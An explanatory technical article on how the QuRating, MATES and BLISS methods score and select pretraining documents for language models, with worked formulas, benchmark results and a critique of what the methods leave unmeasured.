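# How QuRating, MATES and BLISS select pretraining data, and what they leave unmeasured

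## What is pretraining data selection, and what does a learned selector consist of?

Pretraining data selection means choosing which documents to pretrain a language model on, from a pool too large to use in full. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from ordinary text rather than from instructions or feedback. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The next-token loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the average loss.

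Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, an archive of scraped pages, held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Research on data selection often uses two smaller corpora, C4 and SlimPajama. C4 is about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English text from Common Crawl. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) divides it into about 217 million slices of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 220 billion tokens in total. SlimPajama combines web pages with Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and question-and-answer forums.

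Pretraining is usually limited by compute rather than by the supply of text. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) observe in *MATES* that the web contains orders of magnitude more text than a training budget can process. Because the budget fixes how many tokens the model will see, including one document means leaving out another. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) chose from 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama and trained each of their main models on 30 billion, about one token in nine.

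Small models now often choose the documents used for pretraining. A selector consists of a model that scores candidate documents and a sampling rule that uses the scores to decide which ones to include. The language model trained on the selected documents is called the target model. QuRating (2024), MATES (2024) and BLISS (2026) each describe a selector. MATES uses QuRating as a baseline, and BLISS uses both.

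### Filtering, deduplication, mixing and scoring

Rule-based filtering applies hand-written tests to each page. The C4 rules drop pages with fewer than five sentences and lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. The Gopher rules, which DeepMind wrote for a model of that name, keep documents of 50 to 100,000 words with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. Such tests take little compute and are easy to inspect. But *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that they capture the surface of a document rather than its value for training. They can also discard a lot of text. C4's punctuation rule alone removes about 30% of tokens.

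Deduplication removes repeated text. The simplest methods look for exact copies. MinHash compares overlapping fragments to catch near-copies, such as the same licence text with a different name filled in. Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Recent pipelines combine these methods. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes removing literal overlaps first and then comparing meaning. The second pass still found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%. Deduplication is meant to improve efficiency and reduce memorisation. Albalak and colleagues cite evidence that a model memorises a passage more readily the more often it occurs, and that this effect grows with the size of the model.

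Mixing sets the share of training data that comes from each source, or domain, such as web text, code or books. Every document within a domain has the same chance of being included, so mixing can raise the share of Wikipedia but cannot make some Wikipedia articles more likely to be included than others.

QuRating, MATES and BLISS score each document and favour those with high scores, so they can choose between documents in the same domain. Wettig and colleagues held the domain proportions fixed in their QuRating experiments, so any gains there came from choosing within domains and not from changing the mix, for example by adding more Wikipedia.

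Scoring usually comes after the other steps, so the random-selection baseline, which draws documents uniformly from the same pool, already benefits from them. A random draw from C4 contains only pages that passed C4's rules, and a random draw from SlimPajama contains only text that its makers had extensively deduplicated. To beat this baseline, a learned selector has to pick up something that these cruder steps missed.

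A score for a single document also can't capture how the document's value depends on the rest of the training set. Engstrom and colleagues define the selection problem as finding the subset of k documents that gives the trained model the lowest expected loss on the target tasks. Testing every subset is infeasible because each would need its own training run and there are far too many. They therefore assume that each document has a fixed effect on the loss, whatever else is in the training set. The effects then add up, and the best subset consists of the k documents with the most helpful individual effects. Yu and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limitations of MATES. The assumption is false for duplicates. Two copies of a good article get the same high score, though the model learns much less from the second. This is one reason to deduplicate before scoring, as Wettig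 and colleagues recommend.

### Signal, predictor and sampling rule

Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a utility function, which gives each document a value, and a selection mechanism, which uses those values to build a dataset. In a learned selector, the utility function has two parts, because it is impractical to measure what the designers care about on every document. The designers obtain a signal of which documents are good on a sample, and train a small model on that signal to predict a score for every document in the corpus. A sampling rule then uses the scores to choose the training set.

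QuRating's signal is a judgment by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, of which of two texts has more of some quality, such as educational value. The signal in MATES is data influence, the change in loss on a reference set when the target model takes one training step on a document. The reference set is held-out text on which lower loss counts as success. The signal in BLISS (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the reference-set loss of a proxy model, a small stand-in for the target model, after the proxy has trained on documents weighted by their current scores.

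QuRating treats quality as a property of the text, so a document gets the same rating whichever model trains on it and at any stage of training. In MATES and BLISS, a document has value only relative to a model, its stage of training and a reference set, so both methods rescore documents during pretraining. This extra work may explain why these methods have been slow to enter practice. An October 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues found a growing number of methods that estimate value relative to a model, but rules and model-independent scorers were still the standard way to build large open corpora because they take less compute to apply at that scale.

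The small model is necessary because measuring every example directly would take too long. In MATES, Yu and colleagues report that measuring the influence of one example on a target model of one billion parameters takes about 2.5 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, measuring all 217 million slices of C4 would take about 17 years of processor time, and the results would become outdated as the target model changed. They therefore measure a sample and use BERT-base, a small language model from Google, to predict the rest. QuRating's predictor is a Llama-type model of 1.3 billion parameters. BLISS fits the three-part description a little less neatly because it doesn't measure a signal for each document. Its score model, which has 31 or 160 million parameters in the main experiments, learns directly from whether the weights it assigns to documents lower the proxy model's loss on the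 reference set.

Each part can fail separately. The signal may favor text that does not help the target model, the predictor may reproduce the signal badly, and the sampling rule may favor high-scoring text too strongly, even when the scores are good. A benchmark result for the finished target model depends on all three parts, so a poor result does not by itself show which part failed.

### From scores to a training set

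The plainest sampling rule sorts the documents and keeps the best. BLISS does this: it takes the top 20% by score, with no random draw. QuRating and MATES draw at random but load the dice. If document d has score s, its chance of coming out on the first draw is

p(d) ∝ exp(s / τ)

where τ is the sampling temperature and the sign ∝ means that one divides by the sum of the same expression over the whole pool. Take three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so their chances on the first draw are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 the chances move closer together. The table also gives each document's chance of being among the two that remain if the rule keeps two of the three.

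| Score | First draw, τ = 1 | First draw, τ = 2 | Among two kept, τ = 1 | Among two kept, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The rule approaches keeping only the top scorers as τ falls towards zero, and random selection as τ grows. In between, scoring one point higher multiplies a document's odds by exp(1/τ), which is 2.7 at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 2. The last two columns show that first-draw chances are a weaker guide to the final set when the rule keeps a larger share of the pool, because even weak documents get in once the strong ones are used up.

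The effect of the temperature τ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. QuRating rescales its ratings to a variance of 1, so a one-point difference equals one standard deviation, and tests temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. MATES also uses a temperature of 1, but applies it to predicted influence rather than ratings, so the two selectors are not necessarily equally strict at that temperature.

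QuRating and MATES both sample without replacement, so no document is chosen twice. The direct way to do this is to draw one document, remove it, recompute the probabilities for the rest, and repeat many millions of times. The Gumbel top-k method samples with exactly the same probabilities in one pass. For each document, it picks a random number u between 0 and 1, computes −ln(−ln u), which is a draw from the Gumbel distribution, and adds the result to s/τ. It then selects the k documents with the highest totals. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* to sample 100 million documents from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The sampling step took six minutes on a single machine.

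Sampling documents with some randomness is useful even when the scores are good, because the best-scoring documents may resemble one another. A target model trained only on those documents misses much of the variety of written text, and randomness preserves some of it.

### Perplexity, zero-shot accuracy and FLOPs

Researchers judge a selector by the performance of the target model trained on the data it selects. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss on held-out text. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that Wettig and colleagues trained on randomly selected text scored 8.96. A lower perplexity means that the model is better at predicting text like the held-out text. A selector that moves the training set away from ordinary web pages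 can raise perplexity on such pages and still improve the model at answering questions.

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right when the prompt contains no worked examples. For multiple-choice questions, the testing software typically takes the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. The MATES and BLISS papers report this accuracy on nine benchmarks, along with the nine-task average: SciQ, ARC-E, ARC-C, LogiQA, OBQA, BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Six of the benchmarks offer four options and three offer two, so blind guessing would average about 33%. The one-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues trained on random data reached 46.4%. At this size, a one-point gain should therefore be judged against the baseline's margin of about 13 points over guessing. The averages in the QuRating paper are not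 comparable, because they cover ten tasks and use prompts with worked examples.

Compute can be measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a computation performs. Pretraining that one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Selection uses FLOPs too, and a fair comparison includes them, because a developer could have used the same operations to train for longer on randomly chosen data.

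### The older selectors

Five earlier methods serve as baselines in this literature. Perplexity filtering scores each document by how well an existing language model predicts it. Developers commonly keep the predictable documents, though Wettig and colleagues tried both ends of the scale. DSIR (Xie and colleagues) estimates how much likelier a document's words and word pairs are in a target collection, such as Wikipedia, than in the raw pool, and samples in proportion to that ratio. This is the formula above with the logarithm of the ratio as the score and a temperature of 1. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) clusters document embeddings, compares those within each cluster and removes documents whose embeddings are too close together. DsDm (Engstrom and colleagues) estimates each example's fixed effect on target-task loss and keeps the most helpful examples. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi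 and colleagues, 2024) ranks examples by how closely the parameter changes they would cause match those that would help on a few target examples. Its designers built it for instruction tuning, a later stage with far smaller datasets, and it takes so much compute on a pretraining corpus that Yu and colleagues ran it only for the smaller of their two target models.

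## How does QuRating turn an LLM's judgments into a choice of documents?

QuRating starts from the judgments of a large language model (LLM), GPT-3.5-turbo. Wettig and colleagues wanted to capture qualities that people notice in a text but find hard to write down as rules. They planned to learn which of those qualities matter by training language models on the selected text.

### Four questions about a pair of texts

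QuRating asked GPT-3.5 to compare two texts on each of the four criteria. For writing style, GPT-3.5 had to pick the text with the more polished and beautiful style. For facts and trivia, it had to pick the text with more of them, favouring obscure facts over common knowledge. For educational value, the prompt told it to look for features such as clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers. For required expertise, it had to pick the text that demands more prior knowledge. A harder text is not necessarily a better one, but Wettig and colleagues included this criterion partly to study how the difficulty of the training text affects a model.

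QuRating drew 250,000 pairs from 500,000 SlimPajama documents. Of these, 200,000 pairs came at random from the whole corpus, and 10,000 came from within each of five specialist domains: Wikipedia, books, StackExchange, GitHub and ArXiv. GPT-3.5 judged every pair on four criteria, with a separate query for each, because its answers got worse when one query covered all four.

The main difficulty was position bias, GPT-3.5's tendency to choose a text because of its place in the prompt. The bias persisted even though the prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to ignore the texts' order, length and language. With long documents, position alone determined the choice, so QuRating compares snippets of at most 512 tokens. QuRating also presented each pair in both orders, collected 20 answers per order, and averaged them. If 36 of the 40 answers favour text B, the recorded preference for B is 0.9. If GPT-3.5 always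 picks whichever text comes first, the recorded preference is 0.5, which is correct because the answers contain no information about the texts. The queries cost $2,820 in total.

Wettig and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 judges texts better by comparing them in pairs than by grading each one alone, which would have been simpler. They ranked ten documents by writing style, from the opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to random characters. GPT-3.5 then either graded each document from 1 to 10 or compared all 45 possible pairs. They measured agreement with their ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pairwise judgments scored 0.79 and single grades 0.61. Ignoring ties, that means about 40 of the 45 pairs were in the right order instead of 36. The single grades also varied more between runs.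 Ten documents and one criterion are thin evidence for a general claim, though the result agrees with older research on how people mark essays. In a heavily curated dataset, single grades also bunch together and no longer separate the documents, which *Introspective X Training* (2026) gives as a reason for comparing pairs.

A larger check used clear-cut cases. For each criterion, Wettig and colleagues collected 40 documents they considered strong and 40 they considered weak, then paired every strong document with every weak one, giving 1,600 pairs. GPT-3.5 agreed with them on 98.5% of pairs for required expertise, 98.2% for educational value, 97.6% for writing style and 91.9% for facts and trivia. For educational value, the strong documents included Khan Academy lessons and science textbooks, and the weak ones included reality television transcripts and gossip posts. This agreement shows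 that GPT-3.5 understood the questions, but it is only weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 separates two ordinary web pages, which is most of what a selector has to do.

### From comparisons to a rating

A sampling rule needs one number per document, but each judgment concerns two. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects them. It gives every text a rating s and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring B to A depends only on the difference between their ratings:

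P(B preferred to A) = σ(s(B) − s(A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If documents A and B have equal ratings, the chance that the LLM picks B over A is 50%. If B's rating is 1.5 higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change these chances, so a rating has meaning only in comparison with other ratings.

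Wettig and colleagues trained a language model, which they call the QuRater, to compute a document's rating from its text. The QuRater can apply what it learns from the compared pairs to documents that GPT-3.5 never saw. The classical method instead fits a separate rating for each item from the many comparisons that include it. *Introspective X Training* describes that approach, with seven comparisons per document. It would not work here because the 250,000 pairs were drawn from 500,000 documents, so each of those documents appears in just one comparison, and most of the corpus appears in none.

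The QuRater is a version of Sheared-Llama, a pretrained model of 1.3 billion parameters, with four added outputs, one for each criterion. During training it rates the two texts of a pair separately, and the formula above turns the gap between the ratings into a predicted preference q. The loss compares q with the recorded preference p:

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Suppose GPT-3.5 favoured B over A in 90% of its answers. A rating gap of 1.5 in B's favour gives a loss of 0.35, while the same gap in A's favour gives 1.55. The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when B's rating is 2.2 higher than A's, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. Training therefore pushes the ratings apart only until σ of the gap matches the share of answers that favoured B.

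On pairs held back from training, the QuRater gave the higher rating to the text GPT-3.5 preferred more than 93% of the time on every criterion. Wettig and colleagues trained and tested only on pairs where at least 75% of GPT-3.5's answers favoured the same text, because they judged weaker preferences to be mostly position bias. This removed between a quarter and a third of the pairs, depending on the criterion, and nearly three quarters of the GitHub pairs for writing style. The accuracy therefore measures how well the QuRater imitates GPT-3.5 only on pairs where GPT-3.5's answers were fairly consistent.

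When the QuRater network was trained from random starting parameters, with no earlier knowledge of language, it still matched GPT-3.5's judgments on 85% to 88% of the pairs. Perhaps much of what GPT-3.5 responds to is visible in vocabulary and format. That would fit poorly with the aim of choosing criteria that surface features cannot easily capture, although starting from a pretrained model roughly halved the errors.

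The method itself seems robust. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with a newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and six criteria specific to teaching material, such as factual accuracy and pedagogical structure. A rater trained from the same Sheared-Llama model agreed with the judge on 89.5% of held-out pairs, and one trained from a newer 4-billion-parameter model agreed on 91.7%. Validation loss fell from 0.307 with 20,000 training pairs to 0.245 with 200,000, then barely changed up to 400,000, so by that measure 250,000 pairs was about the right number. QuRating had to sample each judgment repeatedly because GPT-3.5's probabilities for the answers A and B were not available at the time. *Edu-QuRating* read those probabilities directly from its judge and needed one twentieth as many calls.

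### Rating 260 billion tokens

Wettig and colleagues used the trained QuRater to rate 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama, divided into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Because the QuRater had been trained only on short snippets, they used it to rate segments of up to 512 tokens, then averaged the segment ratings for each sequence.

Rating the corpus took the equivalent of 514 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training AI. That is more than two and a half times the 200 hours it took to pretrain one of the paper's models on the selected text. But the corpus only has to be rated once. Wettig and colleagues published the ratings so that anyone can reuse them for another model, criterion or sampling temperature.

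### What happened when they trained on the selected text

In its main experiment, QuRating trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 30 billion tokens, and tested them on ten tasks, five on reading comprehension, three on common sense and two on world knowledge. The model trained on randomly selected text averaged 44.9 on these tasks and had a perplexity of 8.96. The table gives the results for data selected with QuRating. "Top-k" means keeping only the highest-rated documents, and "reversed" means sampling with the sign of every rating flipped, so that low-rated documents are the most likely to be chosen.

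| Criterion | Perplexity, τ = 2 | Task average, τ = 2 | Perplexity, top-k | Task average, top-k | Task average, reversed, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 8.90 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| Facts and trivia | 8.91 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Educational value | 8.91 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| Required expertise | 8.93 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

Educational value did best of the criteria. At temperature 2, it beat random selection on all ten tasks, by between 0.2 points (on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall) and 3.2 points (on the easier set of ARC science questions). QuRating also fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and had GPT-4 compare their responses. The educational-value model won 57.3% of comparisons against the random-selection model, the only clear win among the criteria.

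Older selection methods did worse than random selection in the same experiment. DSIR averaged 42.9 when it selected text resembling Wikipedia and 43.8 when it selected text resembling books. Perplexity filtering averaged 41.7 or 43.5, depending on which end of the perplexity scale it kept.

A more demanding baseline is a model trained on 50% more randomly selected text, which averaged 46.8, almost the same as the model trained on text selected for educational value. By this estimate, selection saved about 100 processor-hours per model, while the ratings took 514. A developer would need to train six models of this size before the savings exceeded the compute used for rating. That number should fall for larger models if the benefit persists at that scale, because each training run takes more compute while the ratings take the same amount.

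### Why keeping only the best text raises perplexity

Under top-k selection, perplexity on held-out text rose from 8.96 to at least 10.5 for every criterion. The held-out text is a random sample of SlimPajama and includes product pages, forum threads and log files that top-k selection mostly leaves out.

Top-k selection favors highly rated documents much more strongly than sampling does. For a rough estimate, suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the top 30 billion of 260 billion tokens raises the average rating by about 1.7 standard deviations and excludes every document rated less than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Sampling at temperature 2 raises the average by a little under half a standard deviation, and any document can still be selected. The odds of selecting a document two standard deviations above the mean are only about seven times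 the odds for one two standard deviations below it. With this sampling, perplexity was even slightly lower than with random selection.

The effect on task scores is less clear. Wettig and colleagues write in their abstract that selecting only the highest-rated documents (top-k selection) gives poor results. The final results support this for writing style and required expertise, where top-k did worse than random selection. For facts and trivia it did better than random selection, and for educational value it and sampling both scored 46.7. Earlier results had put the educational-value top-k model at 40.2, and Wettig and colleagues thank another laboratory for noticing inconsistencies in the first preprint. The claim in the abstract may date from that version. Top-k's results are still uneven, since for every criterion it did worse than random selection on at least one task.

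Perplexity was a poor guide to task scores. The three models trained on text selected for educational value, using top-k and temperatures of 1 and 2, had perplexities of 10.59, 9.08 and 8.91, yet all averaged 46.7 on the tasks. Selecting for writing style at temperature 2 gave a lower perplexity than any of them but an average of only 45.0. This is probably because perplexity weighs every token of a random web sample equally, while the tasks draw on knowledge and skills that occupy a small part of that sample. A model can therefore get better at predicting web prose without learning more school science. Perplexity is still informative when only the amount of data changes. Training on 50% more random text lowered perplexity to 8.46 and raised the task average. But perplexity cannot rank models trained on differently selected text, which is what the designer of a selector would like to use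 it for.

### Reversing the ratings and reordering the text

The reversed runs, which selected the worst-rated documents, were a control for the possibility that any systematic selection helps, for instance by making the training text more uniform. At temperature 2, they averaged between 44.7 and 45.1, about the same as random selection.

At that temperature, though, favouring text of low educational value lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while favouring text of high educational value raised it by 1.8. The gap is wider at temperature 1, where selection is stricter. There the normal run beat the reversed run by 4.1 points for educational value (46.7 against 42.6), 2.4 for facts and trivia, and 0.8 for required expertise. For writing style, the reversed run scored 0.1 points higher. Comparing the two runs is probably the fairest way to judge how much each rating has to do with learning,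 because both depart from random selection in the same way and differ only in direction.

Selecting documents rated low for facts and trivia or for required expertise slightly improved scores on all three commonsense tasks, by 0.2 to 0.9 points at temperature 2.

Ratings can also be used to order training documents instead of selecting them. Wettig and colleagues took the 30 billion randomly selected tokens and ordered them with the sampling rule, using ratings for required expertise and a temperature of 2. Sampling without replacement tends to draw high-rated documents early, so the order of the draws runs roughly from hard to easy, and the reverse order from easy to hard. Easy-to-hard training averaged 45.5 and hard-to-easy 45.4, against 44.9 for a random order. Only the easy-to-hard order lowered perplexity, from 8.96 to 8.92.

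Wettig and colleagues conclude that ratings can improve a model without changing its training set. Oddly, though, opposite training orders appear to help equally. Sorting by difficulty might be useful in either direction, but the half-point gain might also be no more than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The paper reports one score per condition and no repeat runs, so either explanation is possible.

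### The link to reward-weighted training

Wettig and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of their sampling rule, which connects it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers adjust a pretrained model so that its outputs earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model generates document d with probability p₀(d), the document earns reward s(d), and the penalty has weight τ, then the best possible adjusted model generates d with probability proportional to

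p₀(d) × exp(s(d) / τ)

QuRating reaches the same expression by selecting data. If a kind of document makes up a share p₀ of the corpus, its share of the selected text is proportional to p₀ × exp(s/τ), and a language model trained on that text learns to imitate those proportions. Selecting by rating and then pretraining therefore approximates pretraining on random text and then applying RLHF with the rating as the reward. The sampling temperature has the same role as the penalty in RLHF. The match is inexact partly because QuRating samples without replacement.

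An alternative to sampling documents is to keep all the text and multiply each document's loss by exp(s/τ), a method called reward-weighted regression. On average, drawing a document twice as often has the same effect as doubling its loss.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that the method should work. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried reward-weighted regression on 124-million-parameter models, with rewards for avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide. The method reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models considerably less capable than ordinary training did. Their setting differs from QuRating's in one way that probably matters. They reweighted a fixed set of text, so a low weight meant the model learned less from part of its data. QuRating has almost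 nine times as much text as it needs, so it can replace a rejected document with another that counts in full.

An RLHF reward also describes what the model should write, while a QuRating score is supposed to indicate what the model can learn from. A model may learn a lot of chemistry from textbooks even if nobody wants it to write like a textbook. The equivalence with RLHF holds whatever the ratings measure, so it can't establish that they measure usefulness for training.

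### Is the judge's taste the same as usefulness?

One could object that no step before training the language model tests whether a document helps a model learn. GPT-3.5 judges which of two texts looks more educational or better written, the QuRater learns to predict those judgments, and every validation figure measures agreement with someone's opinion. A document could therefore win all its comparisons and still teach a model nothing new.

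For writing style, GPT-3.5 agreed with human preferences on 97.6% of the clear-cut pairs, and the QuRater reproduced GPT-3.5's judgments with 94.5% accuracy. The ratings were as good as those for educational value by either test, yet selecting on them gained 0.1 points. A mixture of text selected on each of the four criteria averaged 45.7, lower than selecting on educational value alone, possibly because a quarter of the mixture was selected for writing style.

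A high rating also doesn't always mean that a document has the quality being rated. Wettig and colleagues found that some documents rated highly for educational value are about schools and universities but do not teach anything.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for building pretraining datasets, found that the filter that agreed best with human judgments of quality did not select the best training data. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled about 500 web documents by quality, and the study compared several automatic filters with their labels. AskLLM, which prompts a language model for its opinion of each document, agreed with the annotators best. Given one document they considered good and one they considered bad, it ranked the good one higher about 82% of the time. But the model trained on its selection scored 28.5% on the study's benchmark suite, while several simple word-based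 classifiers, with about 73% agreement, led to scores above 31%. Among those classifiers, the ones that led to the highest and lowest benchmark scores agreed with the annotators about equally well.

Some of the judge's opinions do track usefulness. Selecting documents by educational value improved results on all ten tasks, and reversing the ratings made results worse. Selecting by facts and trivia gained 1.3 points, and selecting by required expertise gained 1.1. But the procedure has no way to identify the useful criteria before training a model on the data each one selects. Wettig and colleagues found their best criterion by trying four and comparing benchmark scores, so the choice of educational value is partly fitted to those benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks consist of exam questions, and the prompt asked for text containing questions and answers.

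Garrod and colleagues had a similar result. Their corpus, FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, consisted of web pages that had already passed an educational filter. They kept documents above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure, and trained one-billion-parameter models on a mixture that was 70% web text. In single runs, the average over nine tasks rose from 38.1% to 39.0%. Most of the improvement came from ARC and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. An earlier run had mistakenly used a stricter threshold for pedagogical structure and looser ones for the other two criteria. The resulting model scored 39.6%, higher than the one trained with the intended thresholds.

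## How does MATES measure which examples help the model being trained?

At intervals during pretraining, MATES trains a copy of the target model for one step on a single example and measures whether the loss on a reference set goes down. QuRating instead uses GPT-3.5 to judge the text.

Each example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens from C4. The reference set is 1,024 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a language model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. LAMBADA is not among the nine benchmarks that Yu and colleagues use to evaluate the finished model.

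### From the influence function to one training step

The method starts from the influence function, a tool from statistics. Imagine a model trained until its average loss over n examples is as low as it can go. Now give one example x a little extra weight, ε, and train to the lowest point again. The parameters end up in a slightly different place, so the loss on the reference set changes too. The influence of x is the rate at which the reference loss changes as ε increases from zero. The standard formula, which Yu and colleagues take as their starting point, is

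influence(x) = −g_refᵀ H⁻¹ g_x

Here g_x is the gradient of the loss on x, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying g_x by the inverse of H gives the direction and distance that the best parameters move when x gains weight. Multiplying the result by g_ref gives the resulting change in reference loss.

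The inverse Hessian makes this impractical. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with one billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take two million terabytes, and the matrix would still have to be inverted. DsDm uses an approximation that compresses the gradients to fewer dimensions, but it computes its scores only once, from an existing model. Yu and colleagues wanted to update the scores as the target model changed, and they thought even approximate methods took too much compute to repeat during pretraining.

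They avoid the Hessian by working out what the expensive product stands for. Adding x to the training set is the same as giving it an extra weight of 1/n, which moves the best parameters by about −(1/n)H⁻¹g_x. Substituting this into the formula gives

influence(x) ≈ n × (reference loss with x − reference loss without x)

The Hessian has gone, but the new formula needs two fully trained models for every example. MATES therefore substitutes the target model in its current state for the model trained without x, and the same model after one training step on x for the model trained with it. It also drops the constant n and reverses the sign, so that a positive number means the example helped:

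influence(x) = reference loss before the step − reference loss after the step

If the reference loss starts at 3.200, the influence is +0.004 when the loss falls to 3.196 and −0.003 when it rises to 3.203. Every measurement starts from the same saved parameters, so the loss before the step is the same for all examples, and only the loss after it affects their ranking.

The two quantities in the last substitution can differ. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters directly against g_x, with no inverse Hessian, so it measures how closely g_x aligns with g_ref. To apply the influence function to a model that has not finished training, Yu and colleagues add a constant λ to the diagonal of H. If λ is large compared with the entries of H, the influence function also reduces to the alignment of the two gradients. Otherwise, it can rank examples differently from the one-step measurement.

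This arguably matters little, because pretraining never reaches the lowest point of the loss that the original theory assumes, and selecting data requires knowing what the next steps of training will do. A more serious drawback is that one step captures only immediate effects, so a text that becomes useful after the model has learned something else can get a low score.

Many ordinary web pages score below zero. In Yu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model, 54% of the examples they measured at the end of training raised the LAMBADA loss. The standard deviation of the influences was 0.114, much larger than the effects in the example above. Each influence was measured after a step on one sequence, which pulls the model towards whatever is peculiar to that sequence. A normal training step averages the gradients of 512 sequences, so the result does not mean that half of C4 is harmful.

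### The training loop

Pretraining lasts 50,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens. MATES divides it into five stages of 10,000 steps:

1. Train the target model on randomly selected text for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Measure the influence of 80,000 examples on the model at that point. The examples come from C4 but are not part of the pool.
3. Train BERT-base to predict an example's influence from its text.
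4. Use BERT-base to score every sequence in the pool.
5. Sample 20% of the pool, favouring high scores, and train the target model on that text for the next 10,000 steps.
6. Return to step 2 at the end of each stage, this time measuring only 20,000 examples.

No scores exist during the first stage, so a fifth of the training text is chosen at random. Each later stage uses about 5.1 million sequences, once each. If those are 20% of the pool, BERT-base has to score about 26 million sequences per stage. For the one-billion-parameter model, measuring the examples took about 14 hours on eight processors, compared with four days for pretraining.

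MATES's scorer is built on BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that can process only 512 tokens at a time, so MATES splits each sequence into two halves. It averages BERT's internal representations of both halves into one vector, then multiplies that vector by a set of learned weights to get the predicted influence. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and measured influence. After the first stage, each new round of training continues from the previous scorer, which is why 20,000 new measurements are enough. At step 40,000, Yu and colleagues needed less than half as many measurements when they continued from the previous scorer as when they restarted from the original BERT.

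At a sampling temperature of 1, MATES probably favours high scores less strongly than QuRating does. Yu and colleagues normalise the measured influences, presumably to a variance of 1 as in QuRating, before training BERT to predict them. But predictions that minimise squared error vary less than the values they predict. With a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and measured influences, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so MATES at temperature 1 would favour high scores about as strongly as QuRating at temperature 1.4.

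### How much does the scorer lose?

Yu and colleagues compared data selected by BERT's predictions with data selected by measured influence. They could not measure enough examples for a full stage, so they trained the 410-million-parameter model from step 40,000 for only 200 steps, lowering the learning rate as they went. Selection by measured influence gave a nine-task average of 45.6%, compared with 45.4% for BERT's predictions and 44.8% for DsDm. In their conference slides, they conclude that BERT approximates the measurements "(almost) losslessly".

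Two hundred steps cover about 100 million tokens, or 0.4% of a full run, so even a large difference in the quality of the selected text might barely show. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence is a more direct test. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It reached about 0.7 at step 40,000 in one experiment, but was only 0.50 in another, at the end of the 410-million-parameter run. Scores this accurate can still improve a dataset of millions of sequences, because individual errors partly cancel, but they are much less reliable for any one document.

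### Does influence change during training?

To test whether influence needs to be measured repeatedly, Yu and colleagues measured it at four points in the training of a one-billion-parameter model and calculated the correlation between the measurements from each pair of points.

| | Step 20,000 | Step 30,000 | Step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 0.413 | 0.505 | 0.317 |
| Step 20,000 | | 0.522 | 0.389 |
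| Step 30,000 | | | 0.623 |

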